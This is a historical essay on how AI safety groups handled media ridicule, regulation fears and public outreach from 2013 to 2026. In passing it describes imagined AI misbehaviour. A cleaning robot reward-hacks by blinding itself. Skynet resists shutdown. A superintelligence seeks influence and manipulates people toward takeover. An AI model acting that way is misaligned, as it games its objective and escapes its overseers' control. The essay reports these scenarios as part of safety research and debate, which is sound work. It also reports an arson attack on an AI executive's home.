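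A year later, in *2015 in review*, MIRI's chief operating officer Malo Bourgon (2016) listed coverage in ten outlets, including *The Atlantic* and the *Discover* blog, among MIRI's achievements. Bourgon also listed the panel at ITIF, but did not mention that ITIF had since given the Luddite Award to people who shared MIRI's worries. Contributions to MIRI had grown by 28% to about $1.58 million, and its research team had doubled from three to six.

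| Date | What MIRI wrote about outreach | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|
| April 2013 | "put less effort into public outreach" | Doubtful benefit; FHI and CSER had more prestige |
| Early 2014 | "continue to scale back our direct outreach efforts" | Talks and events had achieved little |
| June 2014 | "Decrease our public outreach efforts" | FHI, CSER, FLI and Russell were succeeding at it |
| July 2016 | "we have deemphasized outreach efforts" | None, though it still expected outreach to attract donors and researchers |

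MIRI didn't mention ridicule in any of these passages, but this is weaker evidence than it looks, because an organisation that depends on donations has little reason to tell donors that it fears ridicule. Soares's cheerful post came out the day before a fundraiser. The dates are stronger evidence, because the policy was already in place in 2013 and MIRI's wording hardly changed after the wave of coverage.

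### The Future of Life Institute's myths

MIRI left publicity to others, but FLI wanted more of it. In *2015*, FLI's review of its year, Conn (2015) wrote that the institute felt "honored to have received so much press". The review appeared on 31 December, ten days after ITIF announced its nominees, but it doesn't mention them or show any fear of ridicule. FLI had held a dinner for the media in San Francisco in June, and in September it joined CSER in presenting AI safety to an audience in Westminster that included many members of parliament. In October it relaunched its website to "draw more public attention" to the risks and opportunities of technology.

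The Future of Life Institute (FLI) thought the press was getting the subject wrong, and it set out its complaints in *The Top Myths About Advanced AI*. The page has no date, but its reading list includes talks from 2017, so the present version is at least two years later than the famous headlines. The first myths it covers are that we know superhuman AI will arrive this century and that we know it won't. When FLI polled the AI researchers at the Puerto Rico conference, their median guess for human-level AI was 2045, and some guessed hundreds of years or more.

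FLI next addresses the idea that only "luddites" who know little about AI worry about it. When Russell mentioned this in his Puerto Rico talk, the audience laughed loudly. The audience included many of the people whose ridicule a safety researcher might have feared, and they were laughing at the stereotype. FLI adds that nobody needs to think the risk is high to support a modest amount of research, just as people insure houses that probably won't burn down. This is a good argument for modest research, but it doesn't help decide between that and the urgent effort Bostrom wanted.

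The best-known passage starts with a headline, "Stephen Hawking warns that rise of robots may be disastrous for mankind", at which "many AI researchers roll their eyes". According to FLI, articles like this usually come with a picture of an armed, evil-looking robot, and they neatly sum up the scenario that AI researchers don't worry about. FLI finds three mistakes in them:

- **Consciousness.** If a driverless car hits you, it makes no difference to you whether the car has experiences.
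- **Evil.** The danger lies in competence, which FLI illustrates with Tegmark's anthill.
- **Robots.** A superintelligence would need only an internet connection. It could make money, out-argue leaders and pay people to do things for it without their understanding why.

FLI also rejects the claim that machines can't have goals. Its example is a heat-seeking missile, which is dangerous to the person it is chasing whether or not it has a sense of purpose. MIRI made a similar argument about Deep Blue in its reply to Searle.

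This passage may reflect a fear of ridicule. FLI distances its own concern from the one that makes researchers roll their eyes, and its anonymous writer sympathises with Rodney Brooks and other roboticists who feel "unfairly demonized by scaremongering tabloids". But if FLI was embarrassed, it responded by explaining itself at greater length. It was also willing to put alarming material on its reading list, including an article called "Artificial Intelligence could kill us all" and an e-book with a *Terminator* scenario that FLI considers more plausible than the film's.

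FLI also argues that the media have made the debate look fiercer than it is. Frightening quotations out of context attract more readers than balanced articles, so two people who know each other's views only from the press will overestimate how much they disagree. In the remark that Soares quoted, Bill Gates put the danger a few decades after machines start doing many of our jobs, but a sceptic who reads about him in a British tabloid may think he expects superintelligence soon.

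FLI's other example is Andrew Ng. FLI says that someone who knows only his remark about overpopulation on Mars may wrongly conclude that he doesn't care about AI safety, when he simply expects advanced AI later and so gives priority to nearer problems. FLI is right that Ng expected a long wait, but he also denied that early work could be useful, and the press didn't invent that disagreement. FLI quotes nothing from Ng to support its milder account.

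### Cleaning robots in place of superintelligence

Some researchers found another way to deal with the headlines, which was to discuss safety almost without mentioning superintelligence. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, published in June, worked at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. Their subject was accidents, which they defined as unintended and harmful behaviour that can emerge when people design machine-learning systems badly. They described five research problems and illustrated each with an imaginary office-cleaning robot:

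- **Negative side effects:** the robot knocks over a vase because that lets it clean faster.
- **Reward hacking:** its designers reward it for seeing no mess, so it switches off its vision.
- **Scalable oversight:** it can't ask about every object, yet must learn to throw away sweet wrappers and keep lost phones.
- **Safe exploration:** it should try new ways of mopping, but never put a wet mop in an electrical socket.
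- **Distributional shift:** habits it learned in an office may be dangerous in a factory.

In the introduction to "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", Amodei and colleagues cite Bostrom's book as the source of much of the public discussion of superintelligence, but write that "one need not invoke these extreme scenarios to productively discuss accidents". They add that doing so can lead to "unnecessarily speculative discussions that lack precision", a complaint they credit to critics including the computer scientist Ernest Davis.

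The problems were familiar. The robot that blinds itself has the same fault as Dewey's machine in 2014, which would try to keep its button pressed forever, and the broken vase is a small version of Russell's polluted river. The paper added detail. To discourage side effects, for example, a designer might penalise the robot by the distance *d*(*s*<sub>i</sub>, *s*<sub>0</sub>) between the present state of the room and its state at the start. But the robot would then try to stop everyone else from changing the room too. The designer could instead compare the room with how it would have looked if the robot had stood still, but standing still is dangerous for a robot halfway through carrying a heavy box.

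Another proposal is to penalise the robot for having too much influence, measured by its "empowerment", which is roughly how much information its choices could pass on to its future surroundings. This also fails, because a button that cuts the power to a million homes offers only two choices, to press or not to press, and so counts as a single bit. Material this technical would be hard for an editor to illustrate with a picture of a killer robot.

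Google announced the paper on 22 June as an attempt to make discussion of AI safety more precise. In the Google post *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, Olah (2016), one of the paper's lead writers, wrote that the risks had received a lot of public attention but that most discussion had been "very hypothetical and speculative". MIT Technology Review described Google as looking for a "middle way" at a time when some AI experts thought speculation about superintelligence was harming the field. Although the paper used a cleaning robot as an example, the magazine still raised the question of whether machines could threaten "humanity as a whole".

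Olah's post and the paper's introduction both suggest a wish to stand apart from the public argument, though neither mentions mockery. The paper describes FHI and MIRI under the heading "Futurist Community", and places MIRI's work at "a more philosophical level". A machine-learning researcher could read that and take up safety research without becoming a futurist. But this was not a break with the safety organisations. FLI's grant programme had supported Paul Christiano, one of the paper's writers, and the acknowledgements thank Krakovna and Dewey.

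Two of the paper's writers, Steinhardt and Amodei, had preferred this approach before the headlines. At the October 2013 meeting, Steinhardt doubted that mathematicians had the best skills for safety work, and both men kept bringing the discussion with Yudkowsky back to the statistical learning systems that companies were likely to build. They may also have liked the cleaning robot example because it sounded respectable, but they would probably have written something similar if Musk had never compared developing AI to summoning a demon.

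### Asilomar, January 2017

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) held its second conference on beneficial AI at Asilomar, California, in January 2017. FLI's *FLI January, 2017 Newsletter* (2017) presented it as the next step after the Puerto Rico conference and the two open letters. FLI's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) describes the aim as finding out what vision the AI community shared, "should it exist". The organisers read reports on the opportunities and threats of AI, compiled a long list of opinions on how to manage it, and tried to reduce the list to a set of principles.

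The participants discussed drafts in small groups and then together. You On AI's *Asilomar AI Principles*, an online reference guide, reports that each principle needed the agreement of 90% of participants to be adopted. Twenty-three principles passed, covering research, ethics and values, and longer-term issues. More than 5,700 people have signed them, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017).

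Under the last principle, superintelligence should serve widely shared ethical ideals and benefit all humanity, not one state or organisation. The open letter of January 2015 had left out the word "superintelligence". Two years later, after headlines, jokes and a Luddite Award, a conference of AI researchers and business leaders included the word in a public document, under a rule that made it easy to remove. This suggests that the coverage had not made the subject too embarrassing to mention.

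Some caution remained at Asilomar, where participants met under what the Future of Life Institute (FLI) called a "FrieNDA", a friendly version of a non-disclosure agreement, and FLI posted talks only with the speaker's approval. The Puerto Rico conference had worked in much the same way, but at Asilomar FLI filmed the talks and expected to post almost all of them. CSER published its own account that month, noting that all three of its founders had given talks or joined panels (CSER, 2017). The first morning was about AI, economics and law, which gave researchers wary of superintelligence other reasons to come.

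### The fear of regulation

Karnofsky wrote most directly about the harm publicity could do. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which explained in May 2016 why Open Philanthropy was making AI a priority, he warned that efforts to raise the profile of the risks could lead to inaccurate media portrayals, and said he believed they already had "to some degree". He feared that these portrayals would prompt premature regulation, which might slow useful work or drive it abroad. Researchers who opposed regulation might then become hostile to any discussion of the risks.

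Karnofsky worried about alienating AI researchers, but he expected them to react with anger rather than amusement. He came closer to a fear of ridicule when he wrote that pushing research without enough advice from leading experts could make people take work on AI risk "less seriously". That concern was about bad research and had little to do with newspapers.

Karnofsky's worry about press coverage affected what Open Philanthropy planned to do. In 2015, when it helped pay for FLI's grants, it had considered poor publicity a minor risk. Now Karnofsky listed a communications strategy among his current projects, said he would keep the benefits of AI in view when discussing its dangers, and wrote that he didn't want to add to an "unfortunate pattern" of inaccurate coverage. He was also wary of paying people to think and talk about the misuse of AI, because they would have an incentive to attract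 as much attention as they could. This is the clearest case from these years of press coverage changing how a safety funder behaved. It made him word things more carefully, but he still published all of this on the open web, along with his estimate of at least a 10% chance of world-changing AI within 20 years.

Karnofsky had also looked for critics. His team asked 35 AI researchers outside its usual circle for a confidential conversation, and by then 25 had agreed. They met fewer strong sceptics than expected, and most people seemed broadly supportive, although few had spent much time on the question. This fits FLI's claim that the press had exaggerated the disagreement. But a few well-known researchers whom Karnofsky suspected of being highly sceptical declined to talk, and those who agreed may have held back criticism because the foundation was about to fund their field.

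By 2017, according to a blogger, Zach Freitas-Groff, most people working on AI safety opposed public outreach. He had asked whether it should be part of the effort, and summarised the replies in August. Freitas-Groff, in *Some Answers about Policy Outreach on Artificial Intelligence*, describes the predominant view as being that only research was useful for now and that "even outreach to elites should wait". That can't have been everyone's view, since FLI had spent 2015 addressing members of parliament and the United Nations. He lists four arguments:

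1. Nobody yet knows how to make advanced AI safe, so there is little to ask the public or governments for.
2. Regulation could tie the hands of responsible developers and leave the field to irresponsible ones.
3. Almost all the problems are in the future, so campaigning now would be like campaigning on climate change in 1900.
4. It isn't clear how harmful autonomous weapons would be, so even that more immediate cause is doubtful.

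The list doesn't include ridicule, but the people who replied may have preferred to give more dignified reasons, and the list comes from one blogger's summary rather than a survey. Still, the first two arguments are substantial and resemble what Karnofsky had written a year earlier, when he thought government regulation would probably be unhelpful.

Freitas-Groff was only partly persuaded. He thought there were already things to ask for, such as coordination between the main developers and rules for autonomous weapons. He also doubted that involving the public would backfire. People might explain the subject badly, but he expected polarisation only if campaigners were confrontational.

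The comparison with climate change in 1900 supports doing research first. The Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius had calculated by then that burning coal could warm the planet, but a campaigner would have had no alternative to coal to offer, and the money would have been better spent on more research. The comparison doesn't help researchers recognise when their situation has become more like that of 1980, and none of the four arguments included a date or sign for when to start talking to the public.

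## What safety researchers later said about the episode

The people who answered Freitas-Groff in 2017 didn't mention embarrassment. Over the next nine years, safety researchers and their allies wrote about it more openly, often because they had come to regret keeping quiet. Their recollections are the best evidence on whether the headlines and jokes of 2014 and 2015 scared researchers away from speaking publicly. If so, those researchers should remember fearing they would look like cranks, date that fear to those years and blame the press for it.

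This evidence comes almost entirely from people who kept working on the subject, since those who left because of ridicule don't write essays about it. Most of the people who stayed also wanted their colleagues to speak up, which gave them a reason to describe earlier caution as timidity.

### Is the *Terminator* a fair comparison?

Yudkowsky was still complaining about the pictures in 2018, when he told the podcaster Sam Harris that people on all sides were annoyed with journalists who insisted on "putting a picture of the Terminator on every single article they publish". That was an exaggeration, at least for 2014. Yudkowsky laughed as he said it, and he didn't claim that the pictures had made him say less.

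In March 2021 Kelsey Piper, a journalist who wrote about AI risk for Vox, made the clearest claim of harm. On the podcast *The Weeds*, host Matt Yglesias played a clip from *Terminator 2* and asked her whether that was for real. She answered that AI risk didn't look much like the film, and that work on it had been "sort of damaged" by science fiction in which robots come to loathe humanity and start shooting. She said people who have that in mind will think the whole subject is ridiculous, and suggested the cigarette company Philip Morris as a better comparison. Piper blamed films, most of them much older than the 2014 coverage, rather than newspapers.

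Writing on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2022, the pseudonymous skluug objected to her answer. Skluug would have told Yglesias that, apart from the time travel, the danger in the film was real. On this view, the case for worrying about AI needs only two claims, which are also the starting point of the *Terminator* films: that people may build machines more powerful than themselves, and that those machines may not share their goals.

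Researchers usually reply that the machines in the films hate people, but skluug pointed out that the dialogue gives other motives. In the first film, Skynet decides to exterminate people because it sees them all as a threat. In the second, it fights back when its operators panic and try to shut it down. Both explanations are close to the instrumental convergence thesis. skluug suggested that the researchers may have been thinking of *The Matrix*, in which a machine compares humanity to a plague.

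This is right about the plot, and it corrects a complaint that safety researchers had repeated for years. But the newspapers mostly left the plot out. Readers can't learn from a still of an armed robot why the robot is there, and the image suggests a war that people might win. On that point, skluug agreed that the films mislead, because they show humans and machines fighting on roughly equal terms, and proposed the description "worse than Terminator".

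Avoiding the *Terminator* cliché could also distort a researcher's warning by making it milder. Dylan Matthews had written a Vox article whose headline said that an AI disaster wouldn't look like the *Terminator* and would be "creepier". He relied partly on a scenario by the safety researcher Paul Christiano in which AI systems seek influence, which he took to mean influence over people's opinions. Christiano replied that he had meant influence in general, with control of the military as a central example, and that this scenario "really is more like Terminator".

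According to skluug, advocates deny the resemblance mainly because people find the film silly and advocates don't want to look silly. The denial can backfire, because a listener who hears "not like *Terminator*" and then a description of machines exterminating humanity will suspect that the speaker is confused or evasive. Other forum users disagreed. Mauricio pointed out that busy engineers and officials decide quickly whether an idea deserves attention, and that many were already sceptical. In a follow-up, skluug accepted that calling the denials dishonest had been too idealistic.

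Another commenter, Aryeh Englander, had often explained AI risk to newcomers. In his experience, the film rarely made the danger seem less plausible, and it made it feel more real. He had repeated the usual complaints about Skynet himself before he watched *Terminator 2*, and was rather embarrassed to find they were wrong. Nobody in the discussion had tested these claims on an audience, though one participant suggested doing so.

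### The fear of sounding weird

In 2022 Rob Bensinger of MIRI tried to explain why machine-learning researchers who became worried about advanced AI so rarely told their colleagues. He thought they didn't want to sound like weird outsiders, and that their peers might take such talk as an attack on the field. He also thought most scientists were unused to planning for harms that their work hadn't yet caused. He concluded that the main problem was that people were nervous about whether their private thoughts fell within the "Overton window", the range of opinions that others treat as respectable.

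Bensinger thought researchers wanted to present AI as important and still sound sober, but that nobody could describe the future of AI accurately and concretely without sounding like "a sci-fi weirdo". So, in his view, they put human-level AI in an indefinite "someday", talked about curing cancer without saying how, or argued about definitions. Oliver Habryka, who took part in the same discussion, suspected that researchers' salaries made it hard for them to see the danger. Bensinger thought that was a small part of the explanation, because researchers could say far more than they did without coming close to losing their jobs.

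A reader with experience at a large technology company said that machine-learning engineers found it so hard to make their systems do anything useful that they couldn't imagine those systems improving themselves. On this account, the engineers kept quiet because they weren't alarmed, not because they feared ridicule.

David Krueger, a professor at Mila, the AI institute in Quebec, has written one of the fullest accounts of those years from inside machine learning. In the second part of his 2026 memoir, "Diary of a 'Doomer'", he recalls his excitement when Russell began to speak out in 2013. Russell was eminent enough that his warnings should have ended the claim that no serious researcher was worried. But people in Krueger's part of the field dismissed him as a practitioner of "good old fashioned AI", the tradition that machine learning had displaced, so they could still object that he lacked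 the right credentials.

Reporters wanted to hear from Hinton, Bengio and LeCun, and Krueger remembers all three playing down the danger. His account is harsher on Hinton and Bengio than the record supports, though he adds that Bengio soon came to think a few people should work on the problem. Krueger suggests that deep learning's leaders had little wish to ask whether its success was bad news because the field was finally succeeding after years as the underdog.

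By about 2016 open mockery had become less common, but Krueger found the reaction that followed stranger. When he told people at conferences that he was trying to stop AI from taking over the world and killing everyone, they would say that was cool and then describe their own work on computer vision. He felt they were treating him as if he were "in a cult", politely changing the subject to avoid hearing his wacky beliefs. He blames colleagues who weren't interested, and newspapers matter in his account mainly because of whom they chose to interview.

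Safety people also advised one another to be careful. MIRI (2024) reported in its May communications strategy that several people had told its new communications manager to hoard credibility and not to spend any "on being weird". She thought they meant well but did not take the advice. She wrote that many people at more diplomatic organisations agreed with MIRI in private but gave a watered-down version in public. A year later, a person who helps select posts for LessWrong's front page regretted having been too cautious and partly blamed the "prevailing messages of caution".

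### Whether it began in 2014

These accounts leave little doubt that people feared looking like cranks, but none dates the fear to 2014 or 2015. Krueger described a field that was already dismissive in 2013, and Bensinger described scientific habits much older than the headlines. Yudkowsky had complained about film comparisons in 2007, and in 2012 the Uehiro Centre's blogger was considering how to avoid looking silly. The episode may have strengthened an existing fear, but none of these people recalled it doing so.

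Bensinger's essay credits the loudest part of the 2014 coverage with doing good. According to the essay, Hawking's careful article didn't break the silence about advanced AI, because trying hard to sound sober signals that a subject is dangerous to one's reputation. Musk then spoke of summoning the demon with no visible embarrassment. Journalists criticized him as if he had committed a gaffe, but the public didn't join in, and after that other people could talk about advanced AI.

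The idea that Musk's warnings made AI risk easier for researchers to discuss is too simple. MIRI was already reporting interest from AI researchers in June 2014, before any of Musk's famous remarks that year. Mockery from technology sites also did Musk no harm, whereas a doctoral student who needs a job depends on the opinion of a few dozen people. The coverage could have made the subject easier for celebrities to discuss without making it any easier for such a student.

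Of these commentators, only Yudkowsky complained directly about journalists' pictures, and he described annoyance. Piper blamed films, and Bensinger and Krueger wrote about colleagues. The best testimony that press coverage silenced experts is still Hauert's from 2015, which was about roboticists.

### Other reasons for keeping quiet

Safety researchers had reasons for avoiding the public that would have applied even if press coverage had been fair. Katja Grace, who founded AI Impacts, collected many of them in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), after spending months asking people why they wouldn't consider trying to slow AI down. She found what she called a "quasi-taboo" on the topic. She was asking about slowing AI rather than about publicity, but most of the objections apply to both.

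One objection was that publicity might start a race. *The AI safety movement needs normies* ("normies" are ordinary people), an article published by Transformer in spring 2026, says that safety researchers worked quietly partly for this reason, and that they had a point, because Bostrom's best-seller helped motivate the founding of OpenAI. If so, the most serious harm from the 2014 publicity came from a reader who believed the warning and responded by building the technology.

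Others told Grace that if careful developers slowed down, reckless ones would win. She answered with a simple game. Two rivals each own ten units of wealth and can spend one unit on building AI, and if only one of them builds, the builder takes everything the other has. Building always pays. Grace then supposed a 50% chance that any building at all destroys both players' wealth. The expected result for one player is:

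| | The rival holds back | The rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| You hold back | 0 | −10 |
| You build | −1 | −6 |

The best move is now to copy the rival, so two players who can talk to each other may both stay out. With these payoffs, building is the better choice whatever the rival does if the chance of disaster is below 45%, and never the better choice if it is above 90%. Grace warned that the numbers were made up. Extinction would be a far greater loss than ten times a research budget, and a larger loss would make the 45% figure much lower. The game shows that "they will build it anyway" isn't enough to settle the question, and that the answer depends on how dangerous a person thinks AI is, but it doesn't show that anyone should slow down.

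Many people also feared, as Karnofsky had in 2016, that a distorted version of the message would reach the public and lead to useless laws. Grace replied that even ignorant regulation is effective at slowing things down. That is enough for someone who only wants delay, but someone who wants a particular safety test needs officials to understand what it is for. Grace agreed that promoting one specific thing is much harder than obstructing a whole area.

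The worry about AI researchers' goodwill comes closest to the events of 2015. Grace quotes Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher, who expected a campaign for regulation to fail and to make AI researchers see safety people as "enemies, morons, weirdos, Luddites, whatever". She also noted that people who love what technology has done for them find it painful to be even superficially on the side of Luddism. She answered that refusing a machine that will probably destroy the world is about as Luddite as refusing radioactive toothpaste. Neither mentions ITIF's award, and the insult is two centuries older, but the word Atkinson chose was one that hurt.

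The belief that only technical work mattered probably explains more than any of these, at least at MIRI. In its January strategy update, MIRI (2024) wrote that it had mostly done alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) and outreach to people who might do such research. It had thought an international halt so difficult that a technical solution looked more hopeful. In December 2020, Soares wrote that the research programme MIRI began in 2017 had "largely failed". MIRI made policy and public communication its priorities in 2023, after it had become less hopeful about its research and found the public easier to talk to than it expected.

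This also fits the earlier dates, since MIRI cut its outreach in 2013 while moving towards mathematics. Other insiders have described the same preference. Transformer cites a 2024 survey that asked 17 prominent safety experts about the field's big mistakes, in which a couple criticised the urge to dismiss public outreach in favour of solving technical problems. But Transformer goes too far in writing that MIRI's leaders had for "decades" treated persuading the public as a distraction, since MIRI ran a public conference every year until 2012.

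### When the warnings went public again

Yudkowsky tested the old fears in 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT. In February he gave the podcast *Bankless* a long interview, and in March he wrote an article for *TIME* that called for shutting down advanced AI development worldwide, because he expected that otherwise everyone on Earth would die. The reception was better than MIRI had expected. The article was the most visited page on *TIME*'s site for a week, and by the end of the year a Senate leader had opened a forum by asking guests for their probability of doom.

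By 2023 the warnings were stronger, which left newspapers less room to exaggerate them. In January 2015 CNET added a threat to mankind that FLI's letter didn't mention. In May 2023 *The New York Times* headlined its report "A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn", a fair account of the one-sentence statement that Hinton and Bengio had signed alongside the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic. In 2014 reporters could quote a physicist and a car maker, but by 2023 the people building the systems were among those giving the warning.

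In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), Soares argued that many people who understood the danger were "being far too cowardly", above all in Washington, and that listeners pick up on a speaker's shame. He recalled urging the other guests at a dinner to speak their minds to an elected official. The boldest warning they gave was that future AIs might help Iran with nuclear material. The official replied by expressing worry about superintelligence wiping out humanity, perhaps starting within three years.

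His main evidence was the early response to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he and Yudkowsky published that September. Of the seven national security professionals they asked for endorsements, five praised the book strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. The economist Ben Bernanke and the actor Stephen Fry also responded. Most people who worked in AI declined to comment, as did most elected officials, though some officials praised the book in private. Endorsements also come from people who agreed to read a book with that title, so they are a poor guide to what reviewers or the public would think. One reader of the review in The Argument, an online magazine, was glad to have a version to share with friends who would find Yudkowsky off-putting.

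Soares also suggested asking dismissive people what they know that the Nobel laureates, the heads of the AI companies and the most cited researchers don't. Critics had used the same appeal to credentials against Musk and Hawking in 2015. Soares's version has the same weakness, because eminent researchers still disagree and LeCun, for example, could ask him the same question.

Soares had advised the drafters of SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, to talk openly about extinction. A friend who had helped write the bill thought it failed because it was slightly too controversial. Soares thought it failed because politicians saw its modest reporting rules as a trick to protect big companies. The endorsements surprised the friend, who still pointed out that the success of speaking openly in 2025 doesn't show that it would have worked in 2023. The same caution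 applies to 2014, when people couldn't yet use a chatbot to see what Bostrom was worried about.

People still brought up Skynet and killer robots in 2025, but the film references no longer ended the conversation. Soares describes Senator Ted Cruz asking Musk, on a podcast early that year, how real the prospect of killer robots annihilating humanity was. Later in the year, an interviewer asked Vice President J.D. Vance whether the government could pause if AI got out of control, specifying that he didn't mean "the ultimate Skynet scenario". Vance answered seriously that he didn't know, because China might not pause too.

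Critics had largely moved on to a different complaint. Krueger says the modern version of "too far off to worry about" is that AI is all hype and talk of extinction is a corporate scam. Ng and Brooks had accused worriers of not understanding the technology, while the new critics accuse them of selling it. Safety researchers' fear of looking like cranks doesn't help them against that charge, and in one way makes it worse, because a researcher who sounds respectable and works closely with the companies looks more like a salesman.

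Noah Wilson, who argued in 2025 for a mass movement on AI safety, complained that the major media had mostly ignored the risk of extinction from AI since 2023, and that reporters had covered the sacking of OpenAI's chief executive in November 2023 as a corporate drama. He asked 100 people to read a three-minute explanation of AI risk, and 79% said it had made them more concerned. Twenty of the 100 were his friends and family, and he had no control group, so the result shows little more than that the explanation didn't put most readers off.

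By 2026 the public was hostile to AI for reasons other than extinction. Transformer reports a poll in which extinction came last among people's concerns about AI in every demographic group. In 2015, too, Americans had worried more about jobs than about survival. Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, feared that a popular movement would drop extinction in favour of causes such as data centres and waste the field's reputation for expertise. In March 2026, between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people joined a march to Anthropic's offices in San Francisco, with Soares among the speakers.

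On 10 April someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Police arrested a 20-year-old man who had written online about the existential risk from AI and had reportedly posted in the public chat group of the campaign PauseAI, which condemned the attack. The Center for AI Safety had already parted with its new director of public engagement, John Sherman, a little over two weeks after hiring him, because he had told podcast listeners that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the laboratories. Sherman said he regretted the remark.
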